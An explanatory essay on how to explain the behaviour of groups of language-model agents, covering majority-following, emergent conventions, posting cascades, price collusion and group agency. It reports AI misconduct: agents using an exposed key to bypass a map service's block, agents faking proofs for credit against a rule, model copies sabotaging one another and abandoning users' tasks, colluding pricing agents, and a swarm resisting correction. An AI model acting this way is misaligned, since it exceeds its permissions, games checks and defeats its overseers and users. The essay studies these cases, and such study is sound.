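An agent's stated reason, that it wanted to answer the user's question, is least useful for explaining workarounds. Wanting to answer a question about a tourist site explains why an agent consulted a map service rather than a weather service, but not why agents tried an exposed key instead of telling the user that Amap had blocked them. An agent that sought a high score from a grader, as Højmark and colleagues' late version of o3 seemed to do, could have given the same reason.

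The Swarmchasers couldn't test the stated motive, because they didn't control the agents' instructions and the messages stopped when the experiment ended. Tencent could rerun the evaluation and tell half of the agents that the user would be satisfied with "not available". If those agents still tried to get around the blocks, a wish to satisfy the user would not explain their attempts.

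## Explaining a population by how its members interact

The agents on Tencent's cloud apparently behaved alike because they had similar instructions and tasks, so an explanation of one will fit most of the others. When agents respond to one another, what each one does also depends on what the others have done. A system-level explanation accounts for such a group's behaviour by its size, connections and rules of interaction.

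### Choosing between k and z

Language models can come to agree on a choice that means nothing. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave half the agents in a group the opinion "k" and the other half the opinion "z". A program then repeated three steps:

1. It picked one agent at random.
2. It showed that agent a list of all the others, under random names, with the letter each one currently supported.
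3. It asked the agent which letter it wanted to support, and recorded the answer.

In *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (*Science Advances*, 2026), the agents had no memory and couldn't see their own previous choice. Models often prefer one name to another, especially "yes" to "no", so the researchers named the options with meaningless letters and kept swapping them at random to cancel any remaining preference. Neither letter earned a reward, and the prompt called the other agents "friends" but didn't ask the agent to agree with them.

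The ten models, which date from 2023 and 2024, were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 2.0, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement within ten rounds in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. A round is as many choices as there are agents.

To explain the difference, De Marzo and colleagues measured how strongly each model follows a majority. Let m be the lead of k, meaning the share of agents who support k minus the share who support z. If 75 agents out of 100 support k, m is 0.5. The probability that an agent chooses k is then roughly

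P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number β is the majority force. If β is 0, the agent in effect tosses a coin. With a lead of 0.5, the agent chooses k 69% of the time if β is 0.8 and 82% of the time if β is 1.5.

De Marzo told ScienceAlert that every model they tested obeys this law and that only β differs between models. But the paper makes an exception for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which sometimes went against small majorities.

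### What happens to a small lead

We can use the formula to work out where a group is heading. Among agents who choose again when the lead is m, the average lead is P(m) − [1 − P(m)], which equals tanh(βm). The group therefore stops drifting when the lead reproduces itself:

m = tanh(βm)

Physicists call this a mean-field equation, because it replaces the individual agents with their average. They use the same equation for the atoms in a magnet. Suppose 55 of 100 agents support k, so the lead is 0.10, and suppose for simplicity that all the agents choose again at the same time.

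| Round | Lead of k if β = 0.8 | Lead of k if β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.85 |

At β = 0.8, any lead shrinks, and the only solution is m = 0. At β = 1.5, m = 0 is still a solution, but it is unstable. The slightest lead grows to about 0.86, with 93 out of 100 agents on the same side. If z has the early lead, the group settles at −0.86 instead. The behaviour changes from one kind to the other at β = 1.

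Full agreement requires a stronger force. Even when everybody supports k, an agent still picks z with a probability of about e^(−2β), which is 5% at β = 1.5. At that rate, a group of 1,000 has about 50 dissenters a round, while a group of ten averages one every two rounds and will often be unanimous. The expected number of dissenters drops below one when β is greater than ½ ln N, where N is the size of the group. This threshold is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. De Marzo and colleagues derive the same threshold by a longer route.

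For most of the models, β also falls as the group grows, so beyond a certain size full agreement becomes practically unreachable. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, about 80 for GPT-4o and about 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. When a group of 150 Llama agents was split each time it failed to agree, it broke into smaller and smaller groups until these were small enough to agree.

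### Why they agreed, and why on k

Suppose 50 agents running GPT-4 Turbo all end up supporting k. They agreed rather than staying divided because their majority force was above the threshold for a group of 50. This could happen without any agent aiming for agreement or any person wanting it.

The equation doesn't explain why the agents settled on k rather than z, because it treats the two letters alike and the group started evenly split. The choice came from chance events near the start, such as which agents the program picked first and how they happened to reply. If the researchers ran the experiment again, the group would be just as likely to settle on z.

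The equation also takes the majority force as given. To explain why GPT-4 Turbo follows majorities more closely than GPT-3.5 Turbo does, we would have to look at their policies and training.

De Marzo told ScienceAlert that in later work, groups of agents that were each well behaved settled into bad collective states purely through conformity, and that reversing the conditions that caused this didn't bring them back. According to AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, the same follow-up study showed that such groups can be unanimous and wrong.

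Adding a preference h for k to the equation, so that m = tanh(βm + h), shows how this can happen. With β still at 1.5, a group that has settled on z stays mostly with z until h exceeds about 0.21. A preference of that size would make an agent facing an evenly split group choose k about 60% of the time. When h is slightly larger, the whole group switches to k. If the preference then disappears, the group stays with k, because a lead of 0.86 is stable even without it. The agents' present preferences therefore can't explain the group's choice, which depends on a preference they no longer have.

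### Agents that match their partners

Agents can also settle on a convention without seeing the whole group. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired two agents at random from a group of 24. Each agent picked one of ten letters without knowing its partner's choice. Both gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent's prompt listed its last five interactions but did not mention that the agent belonged to a group.

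At first the agents rarely matched their partners. But with three of the four models, the whole group was using a single letter by the fifteenth round. The oldest model, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of 200 also reached agreement. Each agent's instructions favoured matching its partner, but no instruction favoured a common letter for the whole group.

In this experiment, groups were more likely to settle on some letters than others. When agents could use the whole alphabet, groups settled on "A", which is easy to explain because single agents nearly always chose "A" on their first turn. The results for ten letters without "A" are harder to explain, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 showed no significant first-turn preference among the ten, yet their groups settled on some letters much more often than on others.

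Ashery and colleagues traced the cause in a simpler version with two letters. In one test, with M and Q, the agents had no significant preference in their first two interactions. If an agent matched its partner in the first, it almost always repeated its letter, and if it failed, it almost always switched. The difference appeared in the third interaction, among agents that had failed twice:

- An agent that had said M to a partner who said Q, and then Q to a partner who said M, chose M next 84.8% of the time.
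- An agent with the opposite history, Q and then M, chose Q next only 45.1% of the time.

The two figures differed, so the letters were not interchangeable. This difference made M slightly more common. Agents that said M therefore matched their partners more often, and matching made them say M again.

Ashery and colleagues describe this as a collective bias among agents that have no individual bias, which is true only of the agents' first choices. A policy covers every history an agent might have, and under this policy, agents already treated M and Q differently after two failures. Testing each agent once, before it has met any others, can't detect that difference.

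### When size settles the outcome

A follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), varies the size of the group. With two words and a memory of five interactions, an agent can have 1,365 different memories. The researchers recorded how likely a model was to choose each word given each memory, then used these probabilities to simulate large groups without running the model again.

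They used pairs of words that carry social meaning. GPT-4o, for example, had no initial preference between "African" and "White", but its groups did:

| Agents in the group | Groups that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

In a small group, a chance early match can spread to every member's memory within a few rounds, so either word may win. In a large group, such accidents mostly cancel out, and a slight but consistent bias in the policy decides the result. Similarly, a coin that lands heads 51% of the time gives a majority of heads in about 51.5% of sets of three tosses, but in about 98% of sets of 10,000.

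The k-and-z model left the group's choice to chance, but such a choice can have a system-level explanation. De Marzo and colleagues had removed any preference by swapping the letters. Where some asymmetry between the words remains and the group is large enough, it settles on the same word every time. The size needed depends on the model and the words. Two agents were enough in one case, while another took around 10,000.

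The group's choice can even go against its members' initial preference. Individual Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". For "her" and "his", all four models had nearly the same individual tendencies, yet groups settled on "her" with two of the models and on "his" with the other two. An explanation based on the agents' initial preferences would therefore get some of these conventions backwards.

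Larger groups were less able to agree in De Marzo and colleagues' experiments, whereas most of Flint and colleagues' groups agreed more predictably as they grew. Flint and colleagues point out that agents in the first setting see the whole group, while agents in theirs meet one partner at a time. A group's size therefore explains its failure to agree only in combination with a rule for what each agent sees.

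Large groups of Llama agents choosing between "less" and "more" kept using both words instead of agreeing on one. According to Flint and colleagues' equations, universal use of either word is unstable for this pair, so a few uses of the other word are enough to start the group drifting back to a mixture.

A settled convention can also change when some agents never follow it. Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the rival name, whatever their partners did. Once there were enough of these agents, all the others switched to the rival name. Displacing the name that groups tended to favour anyway took more of them.

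### Predicting a cascade from one agent

If a group's behaviour follows from its members' responses and their connections, it should be possible to predict the group from measurements of one agent. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) tests this on posts spreading through a simulated social network. Each of the 1,000 agents ran on the same small model, mistral:7b, with instructions to act as a user who wants to maximise engagement. An agent saw a political post and how many of the accounts it followed had shared it, then decided whether to share it too. It got another chance whenever that number rose.

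The prediction took three steps:

1. **Measure one agent.** They asked the model 200 times for each combination of m and k, where k is the number of accounts an agent follows and m is the number of those that have shared the post. The share of "yes" answers is f(m, k).
2. **Allow for repeated chances.** An agent that has seen m contacts share may have had m chances to do so itself. The probability that it has shared by then is 1 minus the probability that it declined every time. If it shares with a probability of 0.1 at the first chance and 0.3 at the second, the result is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.37.
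3. **Put the agents on a network.** They looked for a level of sharing that reproduces itself, much as the lead does in m = tanh(βm), but taking account of how many contacts different agents have.

The predictions closely matched full simulations in which the language model made every decision. This included the point at which a few more initial sharers set off a large cascade. The worst match was for a post about defunding the police, which spread slightly earlier than predicted.

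An agent's likelihood of sharing a post depended on how many of its contacts had shared it, as well as on the fraction that had. An agent that had seen 2 out of 10 contacts share a post almost never shared it itself, but one that had seen 20 out of 100 did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. Baumann and Starnini averaged out this difference and predicted the cascades again. On a network with a few very well-connected agents, the averaged response wrongly predicted a huge cascade from almost no initial sharers. In the full simulations, a huge cascade required between about 6% and 15% of the agents to share initially, depending on the post.

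The averaged response sometimes erred the other way and missed a cascade. For the post "Everybody should have the right to own a gun", an agent that followed three accounts shared it 82% of the time after seeing only one of them do so. On a sparse network, this was enough for the post to spread from 1.6% of the agents to about 73%.

Baumann and Starnini say that their success is unsurprising, because the agents had no memory and saw only the post and two numbers. Real agents remember earlier posts and read the comments. The same method could work for them, but someone would have to measure how they respond to everything that influences them.

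### High prices without an agreement

Pricing programs are the example that worries regulators most. If two shops each try to undercut the other, prices fall to a competitive level, where neither shop could increase its immediate profit by changing only its own price. If the shops act as one monopoly, they can charge more and share a larger profit. Companies that agree to do this usually break the law.

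Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two Q-learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. Each could choose from 15 prices, remembered only the last round's prices, and received its own profit as its reward. The programs couldn't communicate and knew nothing about the market at the start. The researchers measured how far profits had risen above the competitive level:

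profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The average gain was between 70% and 90% across the settings tested. When one program cut its price, the other cut its own for a while, and both then gradually returned to the old price. A price cut was therefore unprofitable in the long run.

Two controls support this account. Programs without memory can't punish a price cut, and they made only modest gains. Punishment is also a weak deterrent for programs that give little weight to the future, and in one such setting the gain fell from over 80% to 16%.

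These programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, which made some economists doubt that companies would use them. Language models don't have this drawback. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. They told each agent to maximise its user's long-run profit, without suggesting that it cooperate, punish price cuts or avoid price wars, and without revealing that its competitor was also a machine. Prices still rose above the competitive level, and they also did so with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

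Small changes in the prompt's wording had a large effect on prices. One version repeated the instruction not to undermine profitability. Another included the statement that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more of the product. Agents with the first version charged considerably more, and their combined profits came close to a monopoly's. These agents also had the information that lower prices sell more, so a lack of it doesn't explain their higher prices.

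Fish and colleagues then tested one of the agents' stated reasons. They returned to an early round, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it set the next price. The agent charged substantially more, so concern about price wars was one cause of the high prices.

Evidence from real markets supports the same conclusion. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations in places with only two stations. Profit margins rose after both had adopted pricing software but not when only one had, which is hard to explain by looking at one station's software alone.

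It is less clear how much of the language models' behaviour comes from interaction. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) notes that their training text includes textbooks on competition among a few firms, so they may have learned that price wars are costly before they ever interact. Calvano and colleagues' programs were not trained on text and learned to keep prices high only by playing against each other. Fish and colleagues leave open what in a language model's training makes it avoid price wars.

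The behaviour is also unintended in a weaker sense here than in the k-and-z experiment. A company that asks for the highest long-run profit has a general intention, and high prices fulfil that intention very well, but nobody need have intended the coordination between rivals.

### Equilibrium explanations

Explanations of this kind often account for where a system ends up but not how it got there. Elliott Sober's 1983 paper "Equilibrium Explanation" discusses an argument by the biologist Ronald Fisher about why many species have roughly as many males as females. If males are scarce, the average male has more offspring than the average female, so parents who produce more sons have more grandchildren, and the proportion of males rises. The reverse happens if females are scarce, so the population moves towards equal numbers wherever it starts.

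Sober pointed out that an ordinary causal explanation describes the events that actually led to an outcome, whereas Fisher's argument shows that many different series of events would have led to the same outcome, so we don't need to know how many males there were a thousand generations ago.

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had language models write strategies for games in which what is good for one player is bad for the group. In one game, every player has 1 unit to keep or contribute. The game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among all the players. Each player ends up with 2 units if everybody contributes and 1 if nobody does. But keeping the unit is always better for the individual, because a player gets back only half of its own contribution in a group of four and about 3% of it in a group of 64.

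Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who could each tell an assistant to be selfish or to serve the collective, and who tended to copy users with higher payoffs. In the larger groups, selfish assistants took over and total payoffs were low. We can explain this by noting that selfish assistants earn more than the others in the same group, so users copy them. If many different starting mixtures lead to the same result, a record of who copied whom would add little to this explanation.

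Such an explanation covers only what the possible histories have in common. At β = 1.5, almost every history ends with one of the two letters ahead by about 0.86, so an equilibrium explanation accounts for the large majority but not for which letter wins.

Pointing to an equilibrium may also not be enough to explain the programs' behaviour. In a repeated pricing game, many different prices can be equilibria, so the programs' being in equilibrium doesn't explain why they reached one price rather than another. In the setting that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, only about half of the sessions ended in an exact equilibrium, but profits were almost the same in the others. What the programs learned by trial and error explains those profits better than the claim that neither program could have earned more by changing its own strategy.

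### Whether individual acts do all the causing

The k-and-z experiment consists only of agents replying one after another. An agent's policy, its input and a random draw together fully cause each reply. The group's majority force may therefore seem to cause nothing, and citing it may seem just a vague way of citing the replies. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim made a well-known argument of this form about minds and brains.

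Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit answered this sort of argument with what they called program explanation. Suppose a closed flask of boiling water cracks. Particular molecules hit the glass hard enough to break it, but because the water was boiling, it was nearly certain that some molecules or other would do so. If those molecules had missed, others would have cracked the flask a moment later. In Jackson and Pettit's terms, the temperature "programmed for" the cracking without itself breaking the glass.

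In the same way, a strong majority force makes it nearly certain that the agents will reach agreement through one series of replies or another. If 1,000 agents with a majority force of 4 all support k, and we make one of them reply "z", the lead drops from 1 to 0.998, and that agent will almost certainly return to k on its next turn. The agreement depends on the majority force, since it would have dissolved with a force of 0.8, but at that stage it doesn't depend on any single reply.

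Kim's side can answer that changing the majority force means changing how every individual replies, so individuals still do all the causing. This seems right. The majority force is a measure of the agents' own responses, not an extra push on top of them. Even the size of the group affects an agent only through the length of the list in its prompt. But it doesn't follow that a record of individual replies would explain as much as the majority force does. From that record we could learn that the 412th agent said "k", but not that the group would still have agreed if that agent had said "z".

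For some questions the list is the better explanation. Near the start, when k and z are tied, one reply can decide which letter wins, and we can't identify that reply from the majority force. The two explanations compete only if someone offers both as answers to the same contrastive question.

Each petrol station's software set its prices, but the software's effect on margins depended on what the station across the road was using. We could describe both programs in full and still miss this if we considered them only separately.

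### Unintended and underivable

People often call the behaviour of such groups "emergent", which can mean that nobody intended it or that nobody could have deduced it from the parts. One can be true without the other. Nobody intended large groups of GPT-4o agents to settle on "African", but Flint and colleagues could deduce that they would from the probabilities of a single agent. Conversely, a company might succeed in getting its agents to develop a shared shorthand without being able to predict any of the words in it.

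The claim about deduction depends on what counts as knowing the parts. In *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026) argue that collective behaviour can't be fully explained by studying agents or their environment in isolation. That is correct if "in isolation" means asking one agent a question before it has met any others, as the example of the letters M and Q showed. But they also describe a group mathematically, with one function for how each agent updates its state and another for what information the agents exchange. Anybody who knew those functions, the starting states and the events in the environment could calculate what the group would do next. So studying agents in isolation leaves out the pattern of exchange, but nothing beyond the agents and their relations.

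Philosophers call behaviour strongly emergent if it couldn't be deduced, even in principle, from complete knowledge of the parts and their arrangement. Behaviour is weakly emergent, in Mark Bedau's sense, if it can be derived, but only by simulating the system step by step. None of these experiments is evidence for strong emergence, because each group ran on computers, and anyone with the same programs, models and random numbers could run it again and get the same result.

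Weak emergence is still a serious limit in practice. Flint and colleagues could record an agent's whole policy because it had only 1,365 possible memories. With ten words instead of two, the same agent would have about 10 billion. An agent on Moltbook reads and writes whole posts, so nobody can list its possible memories.

Researchers can still explain a pattern that they can't calculate. In *Conversable Complexity*, Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026) recommend testing whether simple local interactions are enough to produce a pattern such as a market bubble, then changing those interactions to find out which ones matter. Changing them is essential because different mechanisms can produce the same pattern. Calvano and colleagues discuss an earlier simulation in which Q-learning programs restricted their output, which raises prices. This looked like collusion, but the programs restricted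 output even more when they had no memory and no concern for the future, and so couldn't have been deterring each other. They had probably failed to learn a good strategy.

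## Whether a group of machines is itself an agent

Explanations by majority force, group size or network all start from what individual machines do. Some people think a group of machines can also have a mind of its own. In CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"*, the AI safety researcher David Krueger compares a swarm of AI agents to a colony of bees. The bees collect food, reproduce and fight off predators for the benefit of the hive, and Krueger suggests it might be better to view them as having "one single mind".

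A group agent is a collective with its own beliefs and goals, which may differ from those of its members. If a group of machines were a group agent, we could explain some of its behaviour by what the group wanted, even if no person or individual machine wanted it.

### What makes a group an agent

The best-known account comes from Christian List and Philip Pettit's book *Group Agency* (2011). Building on it, List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives three conditions that any agent must meet, whether it is a person, a robot or a company:

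1. It has states that represent how things are, which serve as its beliefs.
2. It has states that represent how it would like things to be, which serve as its desires or goals.
3. It can act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals and in line with those beliefs.

A company might meet the conditions for agency through its accounts, its adopted strategy and its staff. List argues that some groups really are agents because, as with some AI systems, we can't explain their behaviour well in any other way. Economists treat firms as rational agents to explain their behaviour, and political scientists do the same with states. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) contrasts List's view with the position that collections of people have intentionality only in an "as-if" sense.

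List doesn't count every group as an agent. Treating the pedestrians on a street as one agent explains nothing. Workers on strike act together and may share an intention, but List still locates the agency in the individual workers. A group can also be an agent even when its members disagree deeply about what it should do.

In *Five elements of group agency* (2023), Pettit adds that the group must pursue its goals flexibly as circumstances change, and that its members must knowingly, though not always willingly, go along with this. They follow either an authorised spokesperson or a "constructed voice", roughly a position the group works out by some procedure. The group can then make and keep commitments.

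These conditions do not require the members to be human. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that fully automated corporations could become group agents with beliefs and goals distinct from those of the machines in them.

### Three machines and an update

A puzzle called the discursive dilemma shows why a group's beliefs can't simply be whatever most of its members believe.

Suppose three machines look after a company's software and have to decide whether to install an update. They all agree that they should install it only if it fixes a certain fault (p) and is compatible with the company's other programs (q).

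| | Fixes the fault (p) | Is compatible (q) | Both (p and q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Machine B | Yes | No | No |
| Machine C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each machine's views are consistent, but the majority views contradict one another. A group that adopted them would believe that the update fixes the fault, that it is compatible, and that these are not both true. Nobody could use those beliefs to predict whether the group would install the update, or rely on what the group said about it.

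The group can avoid the contradiction by voting only on p and q and working out the conclusion from the results, but it will then install the update although two of the three machines reject that conclusion. It could instead vote only on the conclusion and not install the update. But if it is asked for its reasons, it will have to deny p or deny q, and most of the machines accept each. Letting machine A decide everything would also be consistent, but B and C reject A's conclusion. Any complete and consistent set of views will differ from the majority's on at least one point.

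In 2002 List and Pettit proved a general version of this result. No procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group views if it lets members hold any consistent views, counts all members equally, and settles every proposition in the same way from the votes on that proposition alone.

A group can even reach a conclusion that none of its members accepts. Suppose the update must also be affordable (r). Machine A accepts only p and q, B only p and r, and C only q and r. Each condition passes by two votes to one, so a group that votes on the conditions will install the update, although every machine rejects one condition.

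"The group installed it because it believed all three conditions were met" is then a good explanation, and it cites a belief that no machine in the group has. But anyone who knew the votes and the voting rule could work out the same result without calling the group an agent. The dilemma shows that a group's views can differ from its members', but it doesn't show that we need the group's views to explain what it does.

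The members may also vote insincerely. In the original case, B opposes the update because it thinks the update is incompatible. If B falsely votes that the update doesn't fix the fault, p fails by two votes to one and the group doesn't install the update. The group's official view is then that the update doesn't fix the fault, although two of the three machines believe it does. To explain this mismatch, we need to know what B wanted.

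### When a group goal predicts well

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, apply a test like Dennett's to groups. They count a group as a collective agent if one can predict what it does by treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed.

One example from Jørgensen and colleagues is a common two-part design for reinforcement learning. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor picks actions that the critic rates highly. Neither part has the reward itself as its objective, since the critic is optimised only for accurate predictions and the actor only for high ratings. The researchers prove that in a simple one-step version, the pair nonetheless behaves like a single agent that maximises reward.

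They also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each citizen benefited up to a point from their own country's pollution but suffered from the world's total, and each country set its pollution level by a vote. The researchers changed how much the citizens valued pollution, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new levels by treating each country as one agent with one goal. For comparison, they predicted that the levels would not change.

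| How the country decides | Error when treating it as an agent | Error when predicting no change |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens pay for their vote's effect on others | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| The median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The group goal removed about 95% of the error under the first rule and about 89% under the second. Under the third, it made the predictions 9% worse, presumably because a country that follows a different citizen each time has no stable goal. A single citizen's views are consistent, so this rule avoids the discursive dilemma on any one occasion, but it doesn't give the country consistent aims over time.

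The simulation is deliberately simple and gives countries goals of the same mathematical form as their citizens' goals. It still shows that the same members can form something like an agent under one rule but not under another.

### Guessing a number together

Language models can't form a group agent if each ignores what the others contribute. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested this with a game that members could win only by doing different things. Ten agents each proposed a whole number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents weren't shown one another's guesses or told the size of the group. After each round, they received only feedback on whether the total was too high or too low.

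Suppose the target is 403. If all ten agents guess 45, the total is 450, and if they all then drop to 35, it is 350. Ten identical guesses always add up to a multiple of ten, so the group can reach 403 only if some agents change their guesses while others keep theirs.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The first contained only the rules. The second also gave each agent a persona, with a name, an occupation and a personality. The third kept the personas and told the agents to think about what the other agents might do.

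To measure whether the agents had become more than a collection, Riedl looked for synergy, which is information that two things provide together but neither provides alone. Imagine a hall light with two switches that is on whenever the switches are in different positions. Seeing one switch tells us nothing about the light, while seeing both tells us for certain whether it is on. The whole of that information, one bit, is synergy. Two accurate thermometers on the same wall are the opposite case, because each repeats what the other shows. In general, the information that two sources give about something divides into four parts:

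total information = unique to the first + unique to the second + redundant + synergy

Riedl used two agents' current guesses as the sources for predicting the pair's next guesses. To rule out chance, Riedl compared the results with those from shuffled versions of the same data. Synergy appeared with all three prompts.

With the plain prompt and with personas alone, three agents' current guesses were almost no help in predicting how far the group's next total would be from the target. The guesses did help predict this when the prompt told agents to think about the others. The agents in these groups also differed from one another most consistently, for example by regularly guessing higher or lower than the rest. Riedl thinks the instruction to think about the others turned small differences between personas into stable, complementary roles.

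These groups didn't win significantly more often, though. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both tended to do better. Members apparently need to agree on what they are doing as well as contribute different things. On a related test of synergy, only about 3.5% of individual groups gave a significant result, less than the roughly 5% expected by chance. The strong evidence comes from pooling the groups, so it is a poor guide to any particular group.

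Thinking about the other agents could also backfire. Agents running on Qwen3, which reasons at length before answering, sometimes got stuck reasoning in loops about how to reconcile their own search with the group's feedback.

Synergy doesn't show that a group believes or wants anything. The two light switches have the maximum possible synergy, and they have no goal. Riedl warns against inferring sophisticated cognition from synergy, since synergy also arises in simple models of contagion. A belief has to represent how things are, and a goal has to make the group adjust its behaviour when something blocks it.

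Researchers could test for a group goal by secretly fixing one agent's guess at a very high number and seeing whether the others lowered theirs until the total matched the target. Even if they did, the agents' own goals might be a simpler explanation for everything the group did, since every agent's instructions already included hitting the target.

### A hundred agents and 71 problems

A Google DeepMind experiment is a harder test, because the agents in it came into conflict. According to Clark's *Import AI 472* (2026), DeepMind had 100 agents running its Gemini 3.1 Pro work on 71 mathematical problems, some of them unsolved, and instructed them not to cheat. The agents could post on a public board, send one another private messages and read every accepted proof in a shared library.

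After about an hour, the agents had correctly solved 37 problems. Then one agent found a way to get credit without a genuine proof. Others learned of it from the library, and within 27 minutes the remaining 34 problems also counted as solved.

Nine agents used the trick despite the rule, and five more hesitated before joining in. Another 24 refused and opposed it. The other 62 never noticed, because it ended so quickly. The opponents warned other agents, complained to the organisers and suggested repairs. One announced that it would prove nothing more until the organisers restored integrity. The Indian Express reports that both the cheating and the opposition arose without human intervention. The opposition failed because nobody was monitoring the complaints and the agents had no way to remove a false proof.

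Ascribing goals to individual agents explains their behaviour better than ascribing one goal to the group. If the group wanted every problem marked as solved, that would fit the rise from 37 to 71, but not the behaviour of the 24 agents that protested, who outnumbered the 14 that cheated. If the group wanted genuine proofs, the 14 would not have cheated. Some agents instead put credit before the rule, while others put the rule first. Individual goals also explain why five agents changed sides. A solved problem left the pool, so honest agents kept losing problems to cheats who had done a fraction of the work, and some took the acceptance of false proofs as a sign that the rule would not be enforced.

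The individuals may not have had different goals from the start, however. They all ran on the same model, and their instructions all included the rule against cheating. Whether one cheated or protested may have depended on which messages it had read, when it had read them, and some chance. If so, one policy produced both the cheats and the protesters, much as agents with identical policies in Ashery and colleagues' experiment chose different letters after different histories.

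The shared library was the nearest thing to a group belief. It recorded which problems the group had solved, and what the agents could work on next depended on it. By the end, it was wrong about 34 problems, and most of the agents that knew about the trick objected. As with the three machines, the official view differed from the majority's, at least among the members with an opinion. But the library is a poor candidate for a group belief because the agents had no procedure for correcting it, so it stayed the same however many of them objected.

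The protesters resemble List's strikers more than a smaller group agent. We can explain their warnings and complaints by what each protester objected to, without adding a goal that belonged to all 24 together.

### Three copies of one model

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes another experiment, in which three copies of the same model worked against one another. Each copy had to rewrite the same Python program in a different language, and at first none knew that the others existed. The researchers did 120 runs for each model they tested, each lasting up to four hours.

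With every model, the copies soon came to believe that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage one another's work. All three wanted the program out of Python, so one could ascribe that goal to the group. From that goal we can predict that the program will leave Python, but not that the copies will keep undoing one another's work. We can predict both from the copies' three incompatible goals and each copy's false belief that the others meant to obstruct it.

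In some runs one copy locked the others out, in some all but one gave up, and in others all three agreed to a truce. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, while most of the runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. Many truces included apologies and a request for a human to step in.

In several runs, copies of Mythos 5 agreed to hold a tournament to see which language produced the fastest program. The copy working in Rust looked for a measure that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and Rust won. The copies working in Go and TypeScript then conceded, although this meant abandoning what their users had asked for.

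After the tournament, "the group has settled on Rust" is a better predictor of those two copies' behaviour than their original tasks are. The group also fits much of Pettit's description, since the copies had a procedure for reaching a single position and kept to the result even when it went against them.

A shared intention may be enough to explain this, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes Michael Bratman's view that people share an intention when each intends that they do something together and intends their plans for doing it to fit together. Two people who both intend to paint a house together don't share an intention if one plans to paint it all green, the other all purple, and neither will adjust. On Margaret Gilbert's view, everyone must openly express readiness to commit jointly, and nobody can then withdraw without the others' agreement. The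 tournament roughly fits both accounts, and neither account requires an agent besides the participants.

To test whether the copies had become a group agent, researchers could tell them something that required a new decision, such as that the Rust version had a serious fault. If the copies decided what to do by a similar procedure and kept to the result, the case for a group goal would be stronger. If each went straight back to its own language, the tournament had ended their disagreement without making them a group agent.

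### Shared weights, shared messages and one mind

Krueger's comparison with bees has something to be said for it. Bees divide up their work without orders from the queen, and so can machines. Anthropic gave 45 agents identical instructions to look for security flaws in 15 software projects, along with a forum for coordinating. The agents built their own tools and learned to specialise in different kinds of flaw. (In the parts of the projects that separate agents also searched, they found about as many flaws for the same amount of computation.)

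A group can have properties that its members lack. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, cites work showing that agents that accept correction individually can resist it as a group. After the Hugging Face incident, a software engineer described the attacking agents' messages to one another as "very hivemind/cult like", but the tone of messages is weak evidence about who or what has the goal.

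Anderson offers two overlapping explanations for why agents in that swarm behaved worse than they might have alone. Contact with the swarm may have made each agent worse, or the swarm may itself have been an agent with worse aims than its members. Researchers could help to separate these explanations by removing an agent from such a group, with its memory intact, and giving it a new task to do alone. If it kept misbehaving, contact with the group had probably changed it. If it behaved well every time they tried this, while the group kept misbehaving, the group's organisation would explain more of the misconduct.

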